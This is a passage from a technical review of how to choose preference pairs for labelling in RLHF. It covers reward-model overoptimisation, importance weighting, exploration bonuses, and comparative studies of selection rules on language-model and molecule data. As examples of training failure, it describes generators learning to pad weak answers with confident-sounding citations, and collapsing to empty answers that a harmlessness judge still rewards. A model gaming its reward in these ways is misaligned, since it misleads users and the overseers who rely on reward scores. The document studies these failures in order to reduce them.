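When candidates come from the current generator, retraining it each round changes the pool for the next. The reward model then has to score outputs unlike those it was trained on, and the existing labels cover outputs that the generator now produces less often.

### How training moves the pool

The usual objective is predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. The generator that maximizes it produces output $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, so a high predicted reward makes an output much more common.

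Suppose 99% of the starting generator's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 1 that the reward model predicts correctly. The other 1% pad a weak argument with confident-sounding citations. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model predicts 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, full optimisation raises the share of padded answers from 1% to 80%. The average predicted reward rises from 1.03 to 3.41 while the average true reward falls from 0.99 to 0.20, a pattern called overoptimisation.

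Few of the old labels could correct the mistake, because only about 20 in 1,000 random pairs from the starting generator include a padded answer, compared with about 960 after training.

An ensemble may not reveal the problem either. If the generator is trained to maximize the ensemble's average prediction, an answer becomes common only when that average is high, which is most likely when all the members overrate it. A criterion that selects for disagreement would then skip the padded answers, as it would skip the long, false summaries in the earlier example.

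*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that labelling more of the starting generator's outputs doesn't always help. If a reward model is too simple to match human judgements everywhere, unlimited labels will only give the best fit to the starting generator's outputs, which is generally not the best fit to the current generator's. In the paper's toy problem, the accuracy of a reward network with only four hidden units fell quickly on current outputs, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

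Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to reuse the old labels but multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight, which is how many times more likely the current generator is than the starting one to write both answers. If it is three times as likely to write answer A and twice as likely to write answer B, the weight is 6. For long answers the weights vary enormously, so a few pairs could dominate the loss. In their language-model tests, they therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of a million into 1.014.

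On Reddit summaries, the method raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. But much of this gain probably came from a separate change, measuring the KL penalty from a recent generator instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. These results are weak evidence that reweighting can replace new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the generator's current answers, and reports faster training and better generalisation.

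New labels address the problem more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of labelling and retraining, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences.

### Fresh candidates and better choices

Labels can become more useful because the current generator wrote the candidates or because the criterion chose well among them. In the example, the most useful labels for the reward model compare a padded answer with an ordinary one. The table gives the expected number of these comparisons in a round of 64 prompts with one label each.

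| Source of answers | Two answers at random | A mixed pair whenever 16 answers contain one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| Optimised generator | 20 | 62 |

With random choice, switching to the optimised generator gives about 16 times as many useful labels, and adding selection then triples that number. If selection comes first, it gives a sevenfold gain, and switching generators then adds a further sixfold gain. The gain from selection therefore depends on what the experimenter has already improved. The right-hand column assumes that the criterion recognises the useful pairs. If every ensemble member overrated padded answers equally, a disagreement criterion could do worse than random choice.

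Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms that partly separate the two effects:

- Offline RLHF collects all the labels on answers from the starting generator, trains the reward model and then trains the generator.
- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels. It retrains both models from their starting weights on all the labels so far, and the new generator writes the next answers.
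- Online RLHF updates both models slightly after each batch and sends a random two of the current generator's 16 answers to each prompt for labelling.
- Information-directed exploration follows the online procedure but uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose the two answers.

The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same simulator evaluated the final generators on 1,000 unseen prompts, so the results show how well each algorithm learned the simulator's preferences but can't reveal errors in those preferences.

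For information-directed exploration, the reward model has 100 additional small output heads, and the program selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most among them. This is the ensemble variance score that Gleave and Irving tested without success. Each head adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random one. Training fits this sum to the labels, but where there are no labels, the random networks can keep the heads' predictions different. This may reduce the excessive agreement that Gleave and Irving found, although the heads still share a backbone.

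The rule is also essentially the infomax rule that did worse than double Thompson sampling in the test by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where the generator never changed. Retraining the generator already moves the candidates towards high predicted rewards, so the criterion may not need to favour them as much. This is only a possible explanation, because Asghari and colleagues didn't compare the two rules.

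Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000, and the other two algorithms also did much better than offline RLHF. The comparison between periodic and offline RLHF comes closest to measuring the value of fresh candidates, because their training procedures are otherwise nearly the same.

Moving from offline to online RLHF changes both the candidates and how the generator is trained. The online generator also learns from the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest, including answers to 64 extra unlabelled prompts per batch. The training signal for each answer is the predicted probability that it will be preferred to the one it is paired with, minus one half, plus a small constant called an affirmative nudge. Performance eventually collapsed without the nudge.

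Asghari and colleagues plot a large advantage for information-directed exploration over plain online training but don't state how many labels selection saved. The information-directed version also uses a larger output head, although they report that this didn't help the other algorithms. The generator trains on the labelled pair too, so the selection rule changes the training examples for both the generator and the reward model.

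Asghari and colleagues estimated their thousandfold gain by extrapolation. They fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates of the offline and information-directed algorithms, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. According to the extended curves, information-directed exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

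*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence on fresh candidates. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when the current generator wrote both answers in each pair, compared with −2.63 when the previous round's generator wrote one and the starting generator wrote the other. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%. Selection may not help even with fresh candidates, and it didn't in the on-policy experiment described in the next section.

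### Choosing which prompts to label

Asghari and colleagues label a pair for every prompt, whereas Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, also choose which prompts to use. Their method scores each pair by the standard deviation of its predicted reward difference, which is the square root of the variance $x^\top V^{-1}x$ in D-optimal design. It finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt, labels the highest-scoring of these pairs and then refits the reward model.

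Das and colleagues show why choosing prompts at random can fail, using an example with $N$ prompts and two answers to each. The first answer's features minus the second's are $(1, 0)$ for every prompt except one, where they are $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first answer is always better by $\alpha/2$.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, uniform sampling has a 99% chance of missing the unusual prompt. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, about 18.4 here, so that experts almost never choose the worse answer. If the sample misses the unusual prompt and every label is correct, the best fit among weight vectors of length at most $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 0)$. This fit ranks the answers correctly for all the ordinary prompts but wrongly for the unusual one, where it predicts a difference of $-\alpha/2$. The chance of this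 failure is at least 98%.

Active selection quickly avoids the failure. After experts provide a label for an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the highest uncertainty, so active selection chooses it next. If both labels are correct, the best-fitting weights equal the true weights.

The example depends on judging a generator by its worst prompt. Uniform sampling loses $\alpha/2$, or 9.2 reward units, on one prompt in 10,000, so its average loss is only 0.0009. The loss could still matter if the rare prompt concerned a medical emergency.

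Das and colleagues also prove that, with active selection, the worst-case loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels. But the bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. In their hard case this factor is about $N$, so the bound becomes useful only at around $N^2$ labels, far more than labeling every prompt would take. The direct argument that two labels are enough is more convincing in that case.

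Das and colleagues tested a batch version of the method on fixed pools. In one test, which used film-review continuations and labels from a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on a selected 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs predicted preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. Another test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with a training set in which 56% of the pairs were close in reward, versus about 43% in the source data. They chose this mix to show the importance of selection, so the result may overstate the benefit on ordinary data. In both tests, generators trained using labels for the selected pairs won about 60% of comparisons against those trained using labels for randomly chosen pairs. The generator stayed fixed while labels were collected, so neither test shows how well the method works when retraining changes the pool.

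### Bonuses that change what the generator writes

A selection rule can't choose an excellent answer that the generator never produces. To address this, exploration bonuses change the generator's training objective so that it produces more of the kinds of output that the labels cover poorly. Experts can then label ordinary samples from the altered generator. However, too strong a bonus makes the generator worse.

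*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that an earlier theoretical form of the bonus fails to encourage exploration. This form trains the reward model to raise the maximum value of the generator's objective. With a KL penalty, that maximum is $\lambda \ln Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ over the starting generator's answers. Adding the same positive constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore raises the bonus, but it leaves the reward differences, and so the generator, unchanged. For several other divergence penalties, the bonus pulls the generator back towards its starting version.

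Practical versions of the earlier methods avoided this failure through approximations. Li and colleagues instead design bonuses that discourage answers the starting generator already writes often. They apply these bonuses only to answers that lost their comparisons, so that training doesn't suppress preferred answers. After three rounds with a KL penalty, their best versions raised win rates from 78.4% to 81.0% on one language model and from 73.1% to 75.0% on another. The best earlier bonuses reached 79.7% and 74.2%, respectively.

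The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Li and colleagues trained on about 12,000 of these, then gave each model 16 attempts at each problem from three benchmarks. The average share of problems solved at least once rose from 56.9% without a bonus to between 61.9% and 62.8% with one. A bonus should help most with such problems, because ordinary sampling rarely finds a correct answer to them. However, a program can check these answers automatically, while an essay needs an expert's judgement.

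Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier bonuses are hard to estimate from a few past comparisons, so a generator may stop producing a kind of answer based on little evidence. Their bonus adds a term of the form $\sigma(u+b)$ for past answers, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $u$ is DPO's implicit reward for an answer and $b$ measures how poorly earlier comparisons cover the pair's features. The measure $b$ is based on the same standard deviation that Das and colleagues use.

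The effect of $b$ depends on how training has already changed the answer's probability. The upward push on that probability is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest at zero. The term $b$ therefore strengthens the push only when $u$ is below $-b/2$, meaning the generator has become less likely to write the answer, and weakens it for other answers. This partly matches the stated aim, but $b$ is only about 0.02 for a typical pair under the experiments' settings, which changes the push by at most 2%.

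Zhang and colleagues compared their method with POPO, which uses the same kind of bonus without $b$. After three rounds, the win rates on prompts like those in training were 74.1% for their method and 73.2% for POPO. On more general prompts, they were 92.8% and 92.4%. DPO without a bonus reached 72.5% and 91.2% on the two sets. On medium-difficulty programming problems, their method solved 18.8% and POPO solved 15.0%. That lead is surprisingly large given how small a change $b$ typically makes, although $b$ can be much larger for pairs with unusual features.

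POPO comes from *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, which argues that the number of labels earlier online methods need can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. This is a particular problem for questions with objectively correct answers, where one answer may be far better than another. With the paper's algorithm, the number of labels grows only polynomially.

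### The bias that selection leaves behind

The accumulated labeled outputs are not a representative sample from any single generator, current or earlier, because many came from earlier generators and the criterion selected an unusual subset. By the end of a 200,000-label run of periodic RLHF, only about one in eight labels is for an answer from the latest generator.

Because selection doesn't make individual labels wrong, a reward model that can represent the true preferences will still learn them from enough varied labels. If it can't represent them, the argument by Ackermann and colleagues applies to selection too, because training will produce the compromise that best fits the selected pairs. For example, a rule that favors nearly tied pairs may produce a reward model that handles subtle differences in style well but makes more mistakes on obvious differences in accuracy.

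Importance weights can correct for how candidates were selected only if every relevant candidate had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring candidates excludes all the others, and weighting can't make up for their absence. Choosing 10% of the labeled candidates at random would give every candidate in the current pool a chance and limit the weights needed to represent that pool to at most 10. It wouldn't supply labels for outputs that only a later generator will produce.

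The same bias makes selected labels unsuitable for testing. Suppose a pool contains 900 easy pairs, of which the reward model gets 95% right, and 100 close pairs, of which it gets 55% right. Its accuracy on the pool is 91%, but its accuracy on pairs chosen for uncertainty could be only 55%. Testing on pairs chosen for large quality gaps would instead make the reward model look too accurate. The test pairs therefore need to be a random sample that is not used in training or selection.

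Asghari and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The separation matters because they also used the tuning prompts to pick the best saved version of the offline generator, so its score on those prompts would be biased upward.

A fixed set of test answers also becomes outdated, because it measures accuracy on the starting generator's outputs even after retraining has changed what the generator produces. Testing the reward model in a later round requires new labels on a random sample of current outputs. Estimating an accuracy of 75% to within three points takes about 800 labels, which could exceed the whole training budget when expert labellers are scarce.

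### The first round

A new reward model has been trained on too few labels to guide selection. The spread of its ensemble's predictions reflects random starting weights, and even a good criterion may need dozens of labels before it beats random choice, as in the image experiments that Clarke cites.

One solution is to select the first batch by features alone, as Das and colleagues do when they pick the pairs whose features differ most. The practical version of their method never uses the experts' answers to select pairs, because its score depends only on the features of pairs already chosen. If the features are fixed, it could choose the entire sequence in advance.

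The random networks in Asghari and colleagues' reward model have a similar effect. They turn different features into different scores, so pairs of dissimilar answers get a high variance even before training. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the untrained model gave the highest variance to the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest to "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". A label on the first pair is more useful, but large feature differences can also reflect length or formatting that experts don't care about.

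Existing labels from a related task can give the reward model a better start. Without them, a random first batch is reasonable, since it represents the generator's current outputs and doesn't depend on an untested uncertainty estimate.

Mistakes caused by first-round labels can persist into later rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that some ways of initialising the generator for each new round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Periodic RLHF restarts the generator from its original weights, which guards against inherited mistakes but requires repeating its training. A stronger KL penalty in the first rounds would also limit the damage, as would shorter rounds, but shorter rounds interrupt the labellers more often. A later section covers this trade-off for chemists.

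## Comparisons on language-model preference data

Two studies from 2026 tested selection rules against random choice on language-model answers and reached opposite conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues found two rules that more than doubled the benefit of fine-tuning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) found no consistent benefit from a different rule, which took about twenty times as long to run. The studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but some of their smaller experiments help narrow down why their results disagree.

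### Thirty models and one pair per prompt

Melikidze and colleagues took about 60,800 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated answers. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered the prompts. The largest Qwen 3 model judged which of the two selected answers was better, and the researchers retrained the reward ensemble after every 64 prompts.

The judge graded each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Language models tend to give many answers the top grade, which makes good answers hard to tell apart. The program therefore averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a 60% probability of 5 and a 40% probability of 4 would produce a grade of 4.6. When the judge was asked to reason before grading, it put all its probability on a single grade for about 88%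 of prompts, and its agreement with UltraFeedback's original preferences fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

They trained two new models on each rule's finished dataset, both from the same eight-billion-parameter starting model. They tested the first, a reward model, on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They tested the second, a generator fine-tuned with DPO, on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. The table gives the gains over the starting model and the judge's average grades for the winning and losing answers.

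| Rule | Winner's grade | Loser's grade | Reward-model gain | Generator gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
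| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that select for large quality gaps, did well on both measures. InfoMax, which selects for uncertainty, chose reward-model data that scored 0.019 higher than randomly chosen data, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which select for the best answers, did worse than random choice on both measures.

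The label savings given earlier were likewise larger for the generator (five sixths or more) than for the reward model (about a third). Random choice also did well on the reward model's learning curves, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than quality gaps for training a reward model.

AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the generator average, because DRTS gained 0.259 on it and random choice gained 0.077. Over the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random choice. Most of the remaining lead over random choice came from the truthfulness benchmark. On instruction following, DeltaUCB did no better than random choice.

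The reward-model results are less certain. Over five repeats, DRTS averaged +0.277 on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the single run with random choice. The generator gains were more stable, at +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB.

Tuning may explain part of the drop. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark. Random choice had no equivalent settings to tune. Even if all 12 combinations were equally good, the best of 12 runs would on average score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. DRTS's repeats had a standard deviation of 0.025, so this effect would be about 0.04, enough to account for its whole drop. DeltaUCB's repeats varied by only 0.011, too little for the effect to account for its whole drop. The repeats may also have used settings chosen for the generator,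 which differ from the best ones for the reward model.

Reward models trained on data chosen by DeltaUCB also beat those trained on randomly chosen data on three other prompt sets, by 0.023 to 0.039, although one of these sets includes the UltraFeedback prompts. DRTS was less consistent. On the largest set, with 272,000 prompts, random choice gained 0.360, DRTS 0.348 and InfoMax 0.306. When the data were used to fine-tune generators, DRTS and DeltaUCB each gained at least twice as much as random choice on all four sets.

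### What a reward model needs and what a generator needs

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the generator results to the quality gap between the two answers in a pair. In the table, rules with gaps below one grade gained less than 0.05, and rules with gaps above 1.6 grades gained more than 0.11. Widening the gap beyond 1.6 grades made little difference.

This is plausible because DPO makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, so the generator learns whatever separates the two. Double Thompson sampling found slightly better winners than DRTS did, but its losers were nearly as good as its winners. Most differences within such a pair are probably matters of wording that vary from pair to pair and cancel out. When the grades differ by almost three points, the loser usually has a serious fault that the generator can learn to avoid.

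Reward-model gains don't follow the gap in this way. The Qwen pairs have a larger gap than random pairs but train a much worse reward model. One likely reason is that the large model's answer always counts as better, so a reward model can fit the data by learning to recognise that model's style. This doesn't work on answers from other sources. The generator can still benefit from the same pairs, because imitating the model that is 50 times larger usually improves its writing.

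InfoMax has the opposite problem. It often picks answers from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict. Its preferred answers had an average grade of 3.67, barely above that of the rejected answers under random selection. Comparing mediocre answers can help a reward model, which has to score bad answers as well as good ones, but it does little to improve a generator.

The choice of judge produced a similar mismatch. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, well above the Qwen judge's 0.744. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores as labels for fine-tuning in early experiments, the resulting generators were significantly worse, so they kept the Qwen judge.

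Large gaps can also help a reward model when there are few pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares pairing the best of $N$ answers with the worst and with a random one. The best-and-worst pairs trained more accurate reward models on small datasets, but the two methods performed similarly on large ones. In one comparison, 2,048 pairs from sets of 16 answers worked as well as 8,192 pairs from sets of two. However, finding the best of 16 requires judging all of them, so the smaller set of pairs requires judging 32,768 answers instead of 16,384.

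Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a selection rule directly from what the generator needs. They measure the generator by average true reward minus the KL penalty. If its parameters $\theta$ are close to the best ones, $\theta^\star$, the loss in this objective is roughly proportional to

$$(\theta - \theta^\star)^\top I\,(\theta - \theta^\star)$$

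The matrix $I$ is large in directions where a small error changes what the generator writes. Let $\Sigma_D$ be the average information in one label when a selection rule $D$ chooses the pairs. After $n$ labels, the covariance of the error is about $\Sigma_D^{-1}/n$, so the average loss is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\right)$$

Han and colleagues prove that this expression governs the performance of DPO, and that no other method of learning from the same labels can do better by more than a constant factor. D-optimal design uses only $\Sigma_D$, not $I$.

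For example, suppose the generator has to learn how much length and accuracy matter, and each label is informative about only one of them. An error about accuracy adds four times as much to the loss as an equal error about length. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to length, the loss is proportional to $1/s + 4/(1-s)$. D-optimal design splits the labels evenly, which makes this expression 10. The best split gives one third of the labels to length, which lowers it to 9, so the same loss can be reached with 10% fewer labels. If an error about accuracy added 100 times as much to the loss, the saving would be 40%. Weighting errors by their effect on the generator's output therefore helps most when some of what the labels could teach hardly affects that output.

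The best parameters are unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues calculate both matrices at the starting generator's parameters. They tested the rule by fine-tuning GPT-2-large on film reviews with 175 labelled pairs and Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. In both tests, the rule did better than an arbitrary selection of the same number of pairs. The reported budgets in the second test were 50% and 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs, so it provides little evidence about small budgets. Neither test compared the rule with another active rule.

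The best data for a generator also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, and found much smaller differences between random choice and their own selection rules than with DPO.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
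| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DeltaUCB led random choice by 0.074 with DPO, but by only 0.003 with IPO and 0.009 with SimPO, and these two smaller leads are within the usual variation between runs. DRTS kept a clearer lead with IPO. InfoMax failed badly with IPO, and its mathematics score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

Random pairs with SimPO produced a larger average gain than DRTS with DPO because of AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS with DPO was ahead on the other three benchmarks. With IPO and SimPO, random choice needed large datasets to do well, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer pairs. Most of their advantage with these algorithms therefore came from needing fewer labels rather than from reaching a higher final score.

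### Random choice in online training

Oh and colleagues retrained the generator as they collected labels. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used four models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, first fine-tuning each on the preferred answers in the relevant dataset. In each round of online DPO, they sampled several answers to each prompt from the current generator, used a rule to choose which pairs to label, and trained the generator on the labeled pairs.

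The only active rule Oh and colleagues tested was a version of Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which selects for large gaps in DPO's implicit reward. The labels came from six automated judges. Three were reward models: DeBERTa, chosen as a weak judge; Skywork, a strong one; and Beaver, which specialises in safety. The other three were versions of GPT-5.

The study measured each generator's win rate, or how often the judge preferred its answers to those of the same model before DPO. It also measured the change in each generator's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether training had damaged its general abilities. The study covers 27 combinations of dataset, judge and generator, with three runs of each rule. The table shows how often random choice had the higher average win rate.

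| Judge | Combinations | Random choice ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 |
| All | 27 | 17 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. But in their results with the GPT-5 judges, active selection lowered the win rate by 3 to 19 percentage points compared with random choice. The largest loss was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B's win rate was 85% with random choice and 66% with active selection. The runs varied by only about one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When GPT-5 itself judged answers to UltraFeedback prompts, a generator trained with active selection won 49% of comparisons, so it was no better than before training.

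Small training updates may explain these losses. A pair with a large gap in implicit reward produces a small update unless the generator ranks the pair incorrectly (see the section on high-reward candidates). If the rule mostly chose pairs that the generator already ranked correctly, the generator would learn less from the same number of labels.

Smaller updates could also explain the one benefit that Oh and colleagues report, fewer collapses in general ability. On harmlessness with the Beaver judge, random choice lowered Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. With DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random choice and 0.4 under active selection. In one such collapse, Gemma-2B's answers initially averaged 206 characters, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still gave the generator a win rate above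 70%, evidently because empty answers are harmless.

These averages depend on very few runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, which would result if one of the three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two almost nothing. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Active selection wasn't always safer. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. With Skywork on the same prompts, both rules produced large losses for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B.

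If the stability comes from smaller updates, a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might provide it with less effort. Oh and colleagues didn't test random selection with either change.

### The computing cost of selection

In Oh and colleagues' study, one cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection on the same type of GPU, a 20.2-fold difference. The extra time went into generating more candidates and calculating their entropy and implicit rewards.

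This ratio is so large partly because an automated judge supplies labels almost instantly. If a cycle needed 64 comparisons and an expert spent two minutes on each, labelling would take more than two hours, and selection would add less than three minutes, or about 2%. Selection time is therefore a much weaker objection when labels come from a specialist than when they come from a small reward model.

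Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the answers took 600 GPU-hours, grading them with the judge took another 600, and training the ensemble and choosing pairs took only 32. They graded every answer in advance to compare many selection rules. In ordinary use, the judge would grade only the two selected answers per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

Random choice needs a much smaller pool of answers, because the program can pick two models at random before either writes anything. Generating those answers would take about 40 GPU-hours and grading them another 40, for a total of 80. An active rule would need 672 GPU-hours for the same prompts, or 112 if it needed only a sixth of them to train an equally good generator. It would then use 40% more computation than random choice but only a sixth of the labels.

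### Testing the explanations

The pool of answers is the explanation with the most direct support. Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS with fewer models supplying the answers:

| Models in the pool | Generator gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

DRTS lost most of its benefit when the pool held only the 15 largest models, probably because their answers were all good and it could no longer find large gaps in quality. It worked much better with ten models of very different sizes. In the study by Oh and colleagues, every answer to a prompt came from the same generator, so large gaps were probably rare. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test random choice on the smaller pools, so the table doesn't show how it would compare there.

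The Google DeepMind study by Asghari and colleagues reported a large advantage from choosing among 16 answers by the same generator, so a narrow pool can't be the whole explanation. Their rule used disagreement within a separate reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues used the generator's own implicit reward.

The choice of rule matters. Three of the five ensemble-based rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested produced worse generators than random choice. Had they tested only those three, they would have reached much the same conclusion as Oh and colleagues. The successful rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, used an ensemble built on the frozen features of a four-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which had already been trained to judge answers. Those features probably helped the ensemble separate good answers from bad ones after very few new labels. The implicit reward that Oh and colleagues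 used lacked this prior training.

This prior knowledge may account for much of the reduction in labels. The Qwen heuristic, which relies on prior knowledge alone, produced the largest generator gain. A specialised field may have no suitable reward model or heuristic to start from, in which case DRTS and DeltaUCB would have to learn what makes a good answer from the experts' labels. Melikidze and colleagues leave the effect of a smaller backbone to future work.

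Differences in goal explain less, because both studies fine-tuned generators with DPO and measured the results. The goal matters more within the study by Melikidze and colleagues, where random selection was a strong baseline for reward models but a weak one for generators.

Oh and colleagues suspect that modern base models are so capable that choosing better pairs adds little. The positive results from Han and colleagues fit this idea, since they used GPT-2-large and Pythia-2.8B, which are much older and weaker. But Melikidze and colleagues saw large gains with an eight-billion-parameter model that was bigger than any Oh and colleagues tested and had already been instruction-tuned. A strong base model therefore doesn't rule out a benefit. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

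Another possibility is that active selection helps when uncertainty is concentrated in a few poorly covered areas, and adds little when uncertainty is about the same everywhere. *RENEW* (2026), a study of using preferences to train world models, which predict how an environment will change, suggests this but does not test it. A pool from 30 models probably has more uneven uncertainty than a pool from one, which would fit the overall pattern. But InfoMax found uncertainty concentrated in the erratic answers of small models, and gained nothing significant from it.

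Testing DeltaUCB and random selection on both kinds of pool, with the same generator and judge, would separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the selection rule.

### Judges instead of people

Neither study used human labellers. Han and colleagues did train on recorded human choices in their test with Anthropic's data, but GPT-4.1 judged the resulting answers.

Automated judges make large comparisons affordable, but they don't always agree with people. The Qwen judge used by Melikidze and colleagues matched human choices in 62.7% of the comparisons they checked from AlpacaEval. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that language-model judges' preferences differ substantially from people's on long answers with citations. The length of an answer or the year of a cited work sometimes influenced the judges, and they penalised inconsistent citations differently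 from people.

Such biases could affect active rules more than random choice. If a judge favours long answers, an ensemble trained on its labels will learn to score them higher, and DeltaUCB will tend to pair very long answers with very short ones because their predicted rewards are furthest apart. Labels on random pairs would have the same bias, but fewer of those pairs would differ so much in length. If an automated judge with a similar bias also evaluates the generator, longer answers can look like an improvement, while human experts might see no improvement or find them worse.

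## A comparison with chemists labelling generated molecules

Nahal and colleagues tested four selection rules in a loop that retrained the generator between rounds. They first compared the rules using simulated chemists with varying amounts of noise, then had three real chemists label molecules chosen by one of the rules.

### The generator, the predictor and the pool

The generator is REINVENT, an open-source program built on a recurrent neural network. It writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds as a line of text. The network first learns to write plausible molecules from ChEMBL, a large chemical database, and then trains to raise its score. Each step moves the log-probability of a generated molecule $x$ towards

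$$\ln p_0(x) + \lambda\,s(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the pretrained network's probability and $s$ is a score between 0 and 1. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would train the generator to avoid high-scoring molecules, so it is probably a misprint.) With the default $\lambda$ of 128, this target corresponds to a KL penalty with a weight of only 1/128, so there is little to keep the generator close to its starting point.

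The reward model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 200 or 300 decision trees. Each tree takes as input 2,048 counts of a molecule's small substructures. The trees also serve as the ensemble for BALD. For a yes-or-no property, each tree votes 0 or 1, so its entropy is zero. BALD subtracts the average of these entropies from the entropy of the forest's prediction, so it gives the same scores as entropy sampling. The forest therefore can't distinguish molecules that experts would disagree about from molecules it hasn't learned to classify.

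In a standard round, REINVENT generates 32,000 molecules, 128 at each of 250 training steps. It stores those that score above a threshold and groups them by scaffold, the core structure of the molecule. Once a group is full, a filter discourages the generator from making more like it. The stored molecules form the pool, so every candidate already has a high predicted score, and the filter has removed some of the near-duplicates that could otherwise fill a batch.

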